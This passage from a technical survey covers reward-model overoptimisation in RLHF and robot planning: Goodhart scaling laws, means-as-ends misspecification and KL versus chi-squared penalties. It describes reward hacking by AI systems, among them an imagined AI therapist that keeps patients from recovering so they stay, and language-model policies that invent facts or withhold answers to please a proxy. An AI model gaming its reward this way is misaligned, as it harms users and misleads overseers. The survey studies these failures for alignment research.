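More data reduce chance errors, but they can't add a feature that the reward model cannot represent. The robot that saw terrain only as red, green and blue values had this problem. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about such omissions. The theorem assumes that resources are limited, that more of any feature always uses more resources, and that the learned reward rises with each feature it includes. Maximising that reward then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because reducing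 an omitted feature frees resources for those the reward includes.

In Neth's example, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, so the true reward is x + y. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. An agent rewarded only for happiness starts with both at 3, for a true reward of 6. It can raise happiness without reducing beauty until the true reward reaches about 6.6. After that, it can raise happiness only by reducing beauty. It ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0, so the true reward has fallen to 4.25.

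If both features had started at 2, the true reward would have risen from 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore argues that driving the omitted features to their minimum isn't enough to prove harm, because harm also depends on how low that minimum is and how good the starting point was.

### Means that the agent treats as ends

A reward model can include every relevant feature and still misinterpret people's judgements. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream because they enjoy vegetables, or because they want to be healthy. In the second case, vegetables are a means to an end, and a healthier ice cream might suit that person better. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that confusing means with ends can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

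Their example has three states. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability, here 1 in 15, and reaches a preparation state. From there it can stay, or move on to the goal and then return to the waiting state. The true rewards are 0 for waiting, −1 for preparation and 20 for the goal. The best plan is always to move on, which earns about 1.1 per step. The worst is to stay in the preparation state forever, which earns −1 per step.

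Now suppose that people comparing two steps from the same state prefer the one that leads to the state with the higher value, where value includes the rewards they expect in the future. Standard training assumes that they judge only the immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. The table sets that constant so that waiting scores 0.

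| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

Under the learned reward, staying in the preparation state earns 16.8 per step, compared with about 2.1 for the best plan. The agent therefore stays there and never reaches the goal. An agent with a full belief over reward functions would do no better under the same assumption about people's judgements, because its belief would converge on the same wrong function.

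Even slight confusion can be enough. Suppose the learned reward is

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 13 per cent. If the goal is worth 1,000 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1 in 1,000, it gets stuck at a β of 0.2 per cent. The agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay in the preparation state indefinitely, so a small mistaken reward for preparation outweighs the large but occasional reward for reaching the goal.

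Marklund and colleagues prove this only for the three-state example, but they point to similar behaviour in an earlier experiment by Borja Ibarz and others. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute but never builds up to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave and the therapist would earn no more reward.

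An agent can get stuck like this only if it can return to the same situation repeatedly, so the danger is greater for agents that act over many steps than for a model that gives a single response. One way to avoid it is to reward increases in value instead of value itself, much like the earlier bonus for changes in what an agent has learned. The agent then earns nothing for staying in the preparation state.

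One can also interpret people's judgements as measuring how much worse an action is than the best one available. W. Bradley Knox and others showed that an agent can safely maximise this quantity as if it were the reward, provided it is exact. But agents that maximised learned approximations of it performed poorly in several simulated environments.

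## Measured effects of optimising learned rewards

Measuring how far a learned reward misleads an optimiser requires knowing the true reward. Asking people to judge every response would be too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead of human judges. Many later studies of language models copy this design.

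### The overoptimisation curves

The stand-in, or "gold" reward model, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response it scored higher in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

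Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The gold score's gain over its starting value closely followed two formulas:

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

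Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. There is less reason to trust the other formula, because its slope is infinite at the starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure. It fitted well, but so did the best-of-N formula, which is quadratic in d. The rise and fall of the gold score is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

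If true values and errors are Gaussian and independent, the earlier shrinkage formula applies and a higher-scoring response is always better on average, so errors of this kind can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

In the same experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar change in score, so an equal distance does not mean an equal amount of optimisation under the two methods. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Two sizes give only weak evidence about much larger policies.

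### Larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. With reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, below which reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

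Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the possible responses as independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

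where p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The data term reflects the fact that M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n Gaussian draws is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. The formula gives a rough rule for how far to optimise. Ten times as many comparisons justify moving only about 2.3 nats further from the reference policy.

They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 99.0 per cent for log M. The difference between √(log M) and log M was not significant for that proxy. The data clearly show steep diminishing returns, but they are only weak evidence for √(log M) as the formula.

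Aouad and colleagues warn that moving a policy further than the data support risks overoptimisation, but their theory doesn't predict a fall in true reward. The proxy in their proof is the posterior mean of the reward, which isn't subject to the optimizer's curse, so moving too far would bring no benefit but do no harm. The falls that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from ways in which trained reward models differ from a correct posterior mean.

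### Recent results for language models

Later experiments have found the same pattern with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions using rewards based on rubrics (lists of grading criteria). On a separate medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240, then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. In a similar science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning became more verbose, cited more sources and used more legal language. Its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and improved on only four.

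A fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis in which the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a plateau. They trained policies with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters under a KL penalty and measured

share of the proxy's gain that is not real = 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain)

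By the end of training, this share was between 41 and 66 per cent, but the gold score had fallen by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty.

The average gold score stayed steady, but the policies' behaviour changed seriously. The study used two proxies, built on different language models, and each was about 80 per cent accurate on held-out comparisons. One rewarded confident details. Policies trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97 to 100 per cent of tests, up from 83 and 95 per cent before training. The other proxy rewarded displays of diligence. Policies trained against it invented facts less often, but left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 per cent, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. The prompts used to measure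 the gold score rarely tested such behaviour, so a flat gold curve is not enough to show that a policy is still useful.

### Retraining the reward model

A developer can collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit from their reinforcement-learning formula. If k rounds of retraining divide the total distance d equally, the gain becomes

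d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

The second round adds 0.69 × β × d, but the fourth adds only 0.29 × β × d. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances are additive.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even above that level. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

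The best approach was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the policy from its original state. Part of the benefit comes from having more data. But a reward model trained only on the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse, so it matters which responses people compare as well as how many.

Continuing from the previous round's policy was much riskier. In one version, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Gao's formula applies to a single optimisation run divided into shorter stages, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained the policy for 6,000 steps in every round, so this result is not a fair test of the formula. It does suggest that developers should retrain the reward model before the policy has gone badly wrong.

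*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less resource-intensive method, which updates a small part of the reward model at every training step using the policy's internal activations. The method raised the win rate on a dialogue benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 per cent. But it builds its new training pairs from the responses the reward model scores highest and lowest, without any outside judgement of which is better, so it is poorly suited to correcting the reward model's confident errors.

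### A planner that searches for high scores

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured overoptimisation in simulated robots, for which they knew the true reward exactly. Their robot starts from a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. At each step, the planner makes 256 noisy copies of the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 steps and scores each copy with a learned reward. It gives each plan a weight proportional to

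e^(score / λ)

and executes the first action of the weighted average. Then it plans again. A temperature λ of 3 gives a gentle search, while 0.01 gives a hard search that puts most of the weight on the plans with the highest scores.

In two of the tasks, a simulated animal runs (HalfCheetah) or hops (Hopper). For each, the scorer learned from 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers, who agreed with the true ranking on 73 per cent of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64 per cent for Hopper. In the other main tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. For each of these, a noisy simulated judge labelled up to 2,000 pairs and agreed with the true ranking on 86 to 88 per cent. Bakshi and Bose also labelled pairs for the drawer and plate tasks, without seeing the true returns.

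In the main experiments, the planner used the simulator's true physics, so errors in predicting an action's effects could not cause failures. As a control, Bakshi and Bose ran the same search with the true reward, which they call a perfect scorer. The table gives the average true return and, for the arm, the number of successful runs in brackets. "No search" means giving all 256 noisy plans equal weight.

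| Task and labels | Cloned policy | No search | Perfect scorer, hard search | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 233 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 418 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 852 | 1,090 | 707 (18 of 20) | 504 (11 of 20) |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 852 | 1,090 | 851 (20 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) |
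| Plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 1,051 | 1,139 | 950 (20 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |

Hard search with the learned scorer did worse than the cloned policy in every row. Search with the perfect scorer did better than the cloned policy everywhere except on Hopper, where searching harder lowered the return from 575 to 396. The hopper often fell over, and a 20-step plan can be too short to reveal that danger, so the learned reward can't be the only cause of the poor Hopper result.

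In some cases the point estimate was good enough. On the window task, hard search raised the true return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, whatever the number of labels. Adding noise to the cloned policy's plan lowered the return only a little on this task, and using the scorer to choose among the noisy plans raised it by more. With 2,000 simulated labels, search also became safe on the drawer task, where the return rose from 899 under gentle search to 948 under hard search. On the plate task, the return still fell from 977 to 319 with the same number of labels.

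The failures also occurred with imperfect physics and a different kind of scorer. When the planner used a learned model of the physics, harder search still lowered the return on HalfCheetah and the drawer. A scorer that scored camera images was 87 per cent accurate on held-out drawer comparisons, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only one run out of ten. With 500 labels, picking the highest-scoring of 16 noisy actions did worse than taking a single noisy action on both the drawer and the plate, but with 2,000 labels, picking the highest-scoring action did better for every number of candidates tested.

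### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The scorer for the drawer task was the most accurate of all, agreeing with 97 per cent of the held-out human judgements, yet the drawer never opened. The accuracy figure leaves out pairs that the person couldn't tell apart, of which there were 55 among the 300. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by true return, or dropped 55 at random, hard search opened the drawer in six runs out of ten. When they kept only the pairs that the person had decided, it never opened, even with those pairs in the correct order. Opening the drawer depended on the order of the close pairs, which the person could not provide. In one recorded run, the arm pulled in front of the handle without touching it.

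What matters is how well the scorer ranks the planner's own proposals. For a small amount of search,

true gain ≈ √2 × ρ × (standard deviation of true returns) × √KL

where ρ is the correlation between the learned and true returns across the proposals, and KL measures how far the planner's weights have moved from equal. The prediction matched the measured slope to within 6 per cent in 11 of 13 settings. The drawer scorer trained on 500 simulated labels was 88 per cent accurate on held-out comparisons, but its correlation on the proposals was only 0.07. The Hopper scorer had a correlation of just 0.08 with the true reward per step on its labelled data, but 0.66 on the proposals. The usual checks would have favoured the wrong scorer.

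In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) derive the same first term for text and add a correction proportional to the KL divergence. They estimate both terms from repeated human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, without a gold model. On held-out items, the two terms together predicted the gain in human ratings better than the first term alone.

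A similar check can forecast how a language model will respond to a change in its reward model. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use samples from the current policy to calculate the covariance between the change in reward and features such as length. Before training began, this correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent across starting policies. It also ranked six edited reward models by how much the gap between proxy and gold scores would grow, with a rank correlation of 0.94 over the first 30 steps. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77. Three ordinary upgrades, which were reward models trained on more comparisons, kept their order. A developer who relies on this check should therefore repeat it as the policy changes.

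### When the planner can certify a gain

Bakshi and Bose take the earlier limit on how much optimisation can exploit errors and apply it to the planner's 256 proposals. Let s = √(2χ²), which measures how far the planner's weights are from equal. The true gain falls short of the estimated gain by at most s times the standard deviation of the errors, and the estimated gain is at most s times the standard deviation of the scores.

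If the errors vary at least as much as the scores, the guaranteed gain can't be positive, so the planner can't certify any improvement and should weight all the plans equally. If the errors vary less, it can certify some gain. The best guarantee comes from giving zero weight to plans below a cutoff score and weighting the rest in proportion to their lead over it, with the temperature set so that

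λ × s = standard deviation of the errors

A learned score has no natural scale, so Bakshi and Bose choose the scale on which it best fits the true returns. The standard deviation of the errors is then √(1 − ρ²) times that of the scores, and the planner can certify a gain whenever ρ is positive, though the guaranteed gain may be tiny. For the drawer scorer, which has a correlation of ρ = 0.07, the standard deviation of the errors is 99.8 per cent of that of the scores.

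Putting all the weight on the highest-scoring of 256 plans requires a much better scorer. In that case s is about 16, while the highest of 256 Gaussian scores is typically only 2.8 standard deviations above the average. The planner can then guarantee a gain only if the standard deviation of the errors is less than about 18 per cent of that of the scores, which requires a correlation of at least 0.98. The average result may be much better than this worst case.

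Bakshi and Bose checked the rule at 2,042 simulated states, using the true size of the errors, and it never lost. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in 10 of the 13 settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to meet such a state. The guarantee covers only the choice among proposals at one state, so it doesn't ensure a good result for the whole task.

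### Comparing the remedies

A real planner doesn't know the size of its errors. Disagreement among five scorers underestimated it by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead have someone rank 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the scorer agrees on a fraction c of them, the estimated correlation is

ρ ≈ sin(π × (c − ½))

If the scorer agrees on 75 of the 100 pairs, its estimated correlation is 0.71. If it agrees on 50 or fewer, the planner doesn't search. With this many pairs, a useless scorer can easily appear to have a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 by chance, but the planner would then search only slightly.

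The next table compares this calibrated rule with other remedies. The cautious ensemble subtracts the disagreement among five scorers from their average score. The automatic temperature adjusts λ during the task without using ranked proposals.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 simulated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
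| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| No search | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Cloned policy | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |

The calibrated rule succeeded in all 150 of these runs with the arm and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the cloned policy's return on average. Bakshi and Bose call it the safest remedy they tested, and we agree, but in these arm settings the planner did at least as well without searching. Most of the rule's value there came from detecting that the learned reward was not worth optimising. It also missed some of the available gain on the window task.

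Too much caution can do more harm than trusting the estimate. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared training methods for a language model. Two standard methods that trust the learned reward reached peak gold scores of 1.20 and 1.27, while one that maximised the worst plausible reward reached 0.79.

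The cautious ensemble helped very little except on the drawer with simulated labels, where it helped a lot. There, harder search raised the scorer's estimate of the completed run while the true return fell. Bakshi and Bose think the planner had found states that the scorers overrated but also disagreed about, which made the error detectable. On the plate, and on the drawer with human labels, the scorer's estimate fell too. The planner seemed to keep switching to plans that scored well by chance and then abandoning them, and the scorers agreed too closely for a penalty on disagreement to help.

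In the table, the calibrated rule used rankings by true return, which a real robot wouldn't have. When one of the authors ranked the proposals instead, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer trained on that person's own labels, and the drawer opened in five runs out of ten. With the other author's rankings, it opened in all ten. It also opened in all ten with the first author's rankings after a correction for the large number of ties. Someone other than the person who provided a scorer's training labels should therefore calibrate it.

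Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 ordinary drawer comparisons, let the planner search against it, and then labelled 250 new pairs from the resulting runs. Hard search with the retrained scorer returned 834, compared with 504 for a scorer trained on 500 ordinary labels, though it still failed in two runs out of ten. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, and every run succeeded. That matched the result with 2,000 ordinary labels and beat the cloned policy's 898. Labelling the optimiser's own outputs also helped in the language-model experiments with repeated retraining.

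### From experiments to deployed systems

These experiments show convincingly that optimising a learned reward can reduce the true one, because the researchers could measure both. They also identify causes. For example, comparison with the perfect scorer shows how much of the planner's loss came from its learned reward. The thresholds are much less likely to apply in other settings. With the drawer, a little search began to help after about 1,200 simulated labels, but with the plate it took more than 2,000, and both scorers were small networks. The human labels came from only two people, and most settings had ten runs.

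Experiments with a gold reward model also leave out part of the problem, because they define the model's preferences as correct, while people sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to meet their needs. Gao and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their work, and add that correlations between reward models may make the results differ from those with human judges. If the proxy and gold models share a mistake, exploiting it will look like a real improvement. The planner study found a small version of this problem when the same person trained and calibrated the scorer.

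Real human ratings only partly avoid the first difficulty, because they can also be wrong. Choi and colleagues also tested their predictions only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, while choosing the better of two responses can already reach 0.19. When they trained a language model directly on comparisons, the gain, measured by a fixed reward model, was about half what an ideal optimiser would have achieved at the same KL divergence.

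In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues examined successive versions of three publicly released models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The share of responses with structured formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points when developers trained the models on preferences, then stayed flat in the final stage, which used no reward model. One of the study's proxies also over-rewarded heavy formatting more than any other feature. It is therefore plausible that the same pressure affects released models, but formatting can be useful, and the study did not measure whether these responses became worse.

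Scale could change the results in either direction. Larger reward models were more robust in Gao's experiments, but a more capable policy may find errors that a small one would miss. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to stop holding if models could deliberately manipulate the reward model, but thought their own models were too weak to do so. Wang and colleagues found no text addressed to the grader among the responses they examined, but their policies had at most 1.7 billion parameters.

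## Penalties for moving away from the reference policy

Developers usually try to prevent overoptimisation by subtracting from the learned reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. If rewards are bounded and the penalty is strong enough, an agent can act on its point estimates and provably lose little reward. The usual KL penalty gives much less protection when the learned reward can be badly wrong about rare responses. A chi-squared penalty protects better against such errors.

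### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

Let η set how freely the policy can move, so that a larger η means a weaker penalty. The agent maximises

average reward under π − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Consider the policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward r and then rescales:

π_η = π_ref × e^(ηr) / Z, where Z = average of e^(ηr) under π_ref

Taking logarithms gives r = (1/η) × log(π_η / π_ref) + (1/η) × log Z. If we substitute this for the reward, the agent's objective becomes

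(1/η) × log Z − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_η)

The agent can't change the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π_η is optimal. Any other policy scores lower by its KL divergence from π_η, divided by η. The robot planner discussed earlier weighted its proposals by the same formula, with η equal to 1/λ.

If every reward is between 0 and 1, then e^(ηr) is between 1 and e^η, and so is its average, Z. The ratio π_η / π_ref therefore lies between e^(−η) and e^η. At η = 1, no response can become more than about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy. At η = 10, the limit is about 22,000. If the reference policy gives a certain response once in 22,000 draws, and that response has reward 1 while all others have reward 0, the optimal policy gives it about half the time.

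### Why plain estimates can be enough

Agents that learn from limited data often adjust their estimates for uncertainty, adding a bonus to encourage exploration or a penalty to encourage caution. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that under a KL penalty an agent can do well without either. Their agent draws one response from its current policy and another from the reference policy, and a person picks the better one. The agent then refits its reward model by maximum likelihood and switches to the policy that is optimal for the new estimate.

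The proof has three steps. Let r̂ be the estimated reward. The loss from using r̂ instead of r is at most

η × average of (r̂ − r)²

where the average is over responses from a policy that is optimal for some reward between r and r̂. The loss depends on the square of the error, as it did in linear control.

The bound on probability ratios keeps every policy the agent might use within a factor e^η of the reference policy, so any two of them are within e^(2η) of each other. An estimate that is accurate for the responses in the agent's own data therefore can't be much less accurate for those it will produce next.

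Finally, the average squared error of a maximum-likelihood fit shrinks as 1/n after n comparisons. The loss at step t is therefore roughly proportional to 1/t, and the total over T steps grows as log T. Over a million steps, the sum of 1/t is about 14, whereas √T, the usual rate without a KL penalty, is 1,000. If the agent learns from a fixed set of comparisons, the number of comparisons it needs to bring its loss below ε is proportional to 1/ε, compared with the usual 1/ε².

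Wu and colleagues prove similar results even when people's preferences form a cycle. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) extends the approach to problems with many steps, obtaining the 1/ε rate without pessimism, provided the agent can store a value for every state and action. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) extends it to two-player games with a KL penalty, showing that plain least-squares estimates are enough if the data cover the right combinations of strategies.

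### What the greedy-sampling theorem assumes

If the agent's candidates don't include the true preference model, some error will remain however many comparisons people make. A strong penalty still limits the resulting loss. Suppose the remaining average squared error is 0.01 over the reference policy's responses. At η = 1, the loss is at most e × 0.01, or about 0.03. At η = 10, the limit is about 2,200, which is not useful when rewards can't exceed 1.

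The range of the rewards matters as much as η, because only their product appears in the exponent. Scores between 0 and 10 with η = 1 allow the same changes in probability as scores between 0 and 1 with η = 10.

The theorem also includes the KL penalty in the true objective. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give a response worth 1 and a response worth 0. At η = 1, the optimal policy gives the better response only 73 per cent of the time, yet its loss under the theorem is zero. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, warn that an algorithm whose loss on the penalised objective grows only logarithmically may not do well on ordinary reward.

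Weakening the penalty reduces this problem but makes the guarantee much worse. Suppose the only good response has a reference probability of one in 1,000. The optimal policy gives that response 99 per cent of the time when η is about 11.5, which makes e^(2η) almost 10 billion.

Wu and colleagues state their online bound with a factor of e^η, which is about 22,000 at η = 10. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) trace the full dependence on η through the proofs and find η × e^(2η) for Bradley–Terry preferences and a term as large as η³ × e^(9η) for general preferences. They reduce the dependence for general preferences to η × e^(3η) and remove a measure of the complexity of the set of candidate functions from the bound, though the bound still depends on the number of candidates.

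Under the bound for a fixed set of comparisons, the number of comparisons needed rises steeply with η. If there are 1,000 candidate reward functions, the comparisons cover the reference policy perfectly, and the developer wants a loss below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, the bound requires about 120,000 comparisons at η = 1 and about 78 trillion at η = 10.

These are upper bounds, so an agent may need far less data. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary for greedy sampling. Some methods avoid it, since Ji and colleagues prove a bound that grows only linearly with η for an agent that adds a bonus to uncertain options. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes a similar contrast in learning from a fixed dataset, between plain estimates, whose bounds grow exponentially with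 η, and pessimistic ones.

There is good reason to think that greedy sampling can learn slowly when the penalty is weak. Suppose an agent observes rewards only for its own responses, and two responses are equally likely under the reference policy. After an unlucky start, the agent scores the better response at 0 and the worse one at 1. At η = 10, it will try the better response only once in about 22,000 draws.

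Experiments support this. In simulations by Wu and colleagues with six possible responses and η = 1, greedy sampling did almost as well as methods that add a bonus. Wang and colleagues varied η from 0.5 to 2,000 in a problem with three responses. Greedy sampling lost much less than the method with a bonus at small and moderate η, but lost more once η was large enough to make the penalty weak. Ji and colleagues prove that once η exceeds about √(T/K), where T is the number of steps and K is the number of options, any method's total loss can grow as √(KT) rather than logarithmically. For 100 options and a million steps, that threshold is about 100.

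### Rare outputs with very large errors

With rewards between 0 and 1, an estimate within the same range is never wrong by more than 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens without such a limit. Suppose the learned reward overrates one output by 10,000, and the reference policy gives that output once in a million draws. A policy that gives it 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of

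0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.08

The change adds about 100 to the average learned reward. True reward barely changes, unless the output is very harmful. A developer who checked only the learned reward and the KL divergence would see a huge improvement from a tiny change in behaviour.

No strength of KL penalty works well in this example. At η = 1, the optimal policy gives the overrated output almost every time. Keeping that output's probability below one half requires an η below about 0.0014, but then a response that really is better by 1 becomes only 0.14 per cent more likely relative to the others, so the policy learns almost nothing useful.

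Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average learned reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as we like. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). The construction raises the probability of scores above x to c/x, which adds at least c to the average. For example, suppose the chance of a score above x is originally 1/x², and c is 100. The KL divergence is about 0.13 when x is 10,000 and about 0.002 when x is 1,000,000.

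The formula for the optimal policy fails in this case because the average of e^(ηr) is infinite at every η. The agent can always find a policy with a higher penalised score. If the errors are heavy-tailed but the true reward isn't, a policy can gain unlimited learned reward while its true reward stays no better than the reference policy's.

Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors and the true rewards are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit. They acknowledge that independence is unlikely to hold in practice and that obvious ways of relaxing it make the theorem false.

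They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for random text and for ordinary model outputs looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about those two models, but a stronger search might find worse errors, and optimising a language model is itself a powerful search.

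A developer can rule out unlimited errors by clipping the learned reward to a fixed range. Clipping the scores in the example above to between 0 and 1 keeps the overrated output's probability at or below 2.2 per cent when η = 10. However, clipping also removes real differences in value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose clipped reward would give it no incentive to take very large gains or losses into account.

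### What a chi-squared penalty changes

Chi-squared divergence reacts much more strongly to the overrated output. Raising its probability from one in a million to 1 per cent gives a chi-squared divergence of about 50, compared with a KL divergence of 0.08. If the agent maximises average reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence, the optimal policy satisfies

π / π_ref = max(0, 1 + (r − c) / β)

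where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio now rises in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it is at most 11, compared with 22,000 for a KL penalty of the same weight. With β = 1, the output overrated by 10,000 gets a probability of about 1 per cent instead of nearly 100.

The chi-squared penalty also matches the earlier limit on how much optimisation can exploit errors. With ε for the reward model's root-mean-square error and s for √(2χ²), that limit is s × ε. The penalty subtracts β × s²/2, so

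overestimate − penalty ≤ s × ε − β × s²/2 ≤ ε² / (2β)

This holds for every policy, however far the optimiser moves. The penalty also counts against good policies, though. Let s* be the value of s for a good policy we want to match. Including the penalty on that policy and the chance that the model underrates it, the agent's loss compared with it is at most

s* × ε + β × s*²/2 + ε² / (2β)

The best choice, β = ε / s*, limits the loss to 2 × s* × ε. This is only about eight times the loss that Huang, Block and colleagues prove no method can always avoid. The limit depends on how well the data cover the good policy, not every policy the optimiser might prefer. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for learning from comparisons.

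They illustrate the difference with a choice among four responses. In a version with specific numbers, the reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time and a worthless one almost all the rest of the time. The other two responses each have a probability of one in 2,000. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but neither appears in the data, and the learned reward reverses their values. The table gives the loss compared with always choosing the safe response.

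| Weight on the penalty (β, or 1/η) | Loss with a KL penalty | Loss with a chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 0.145 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.072 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.013 |

A KL penalty works fairly well here at its best weight, but halving that weight makes the loss about eight times larger. The chi-squared penalty is much less sensitive. Huang and colleagues also construct a more complicated example in which no KL setting does well.

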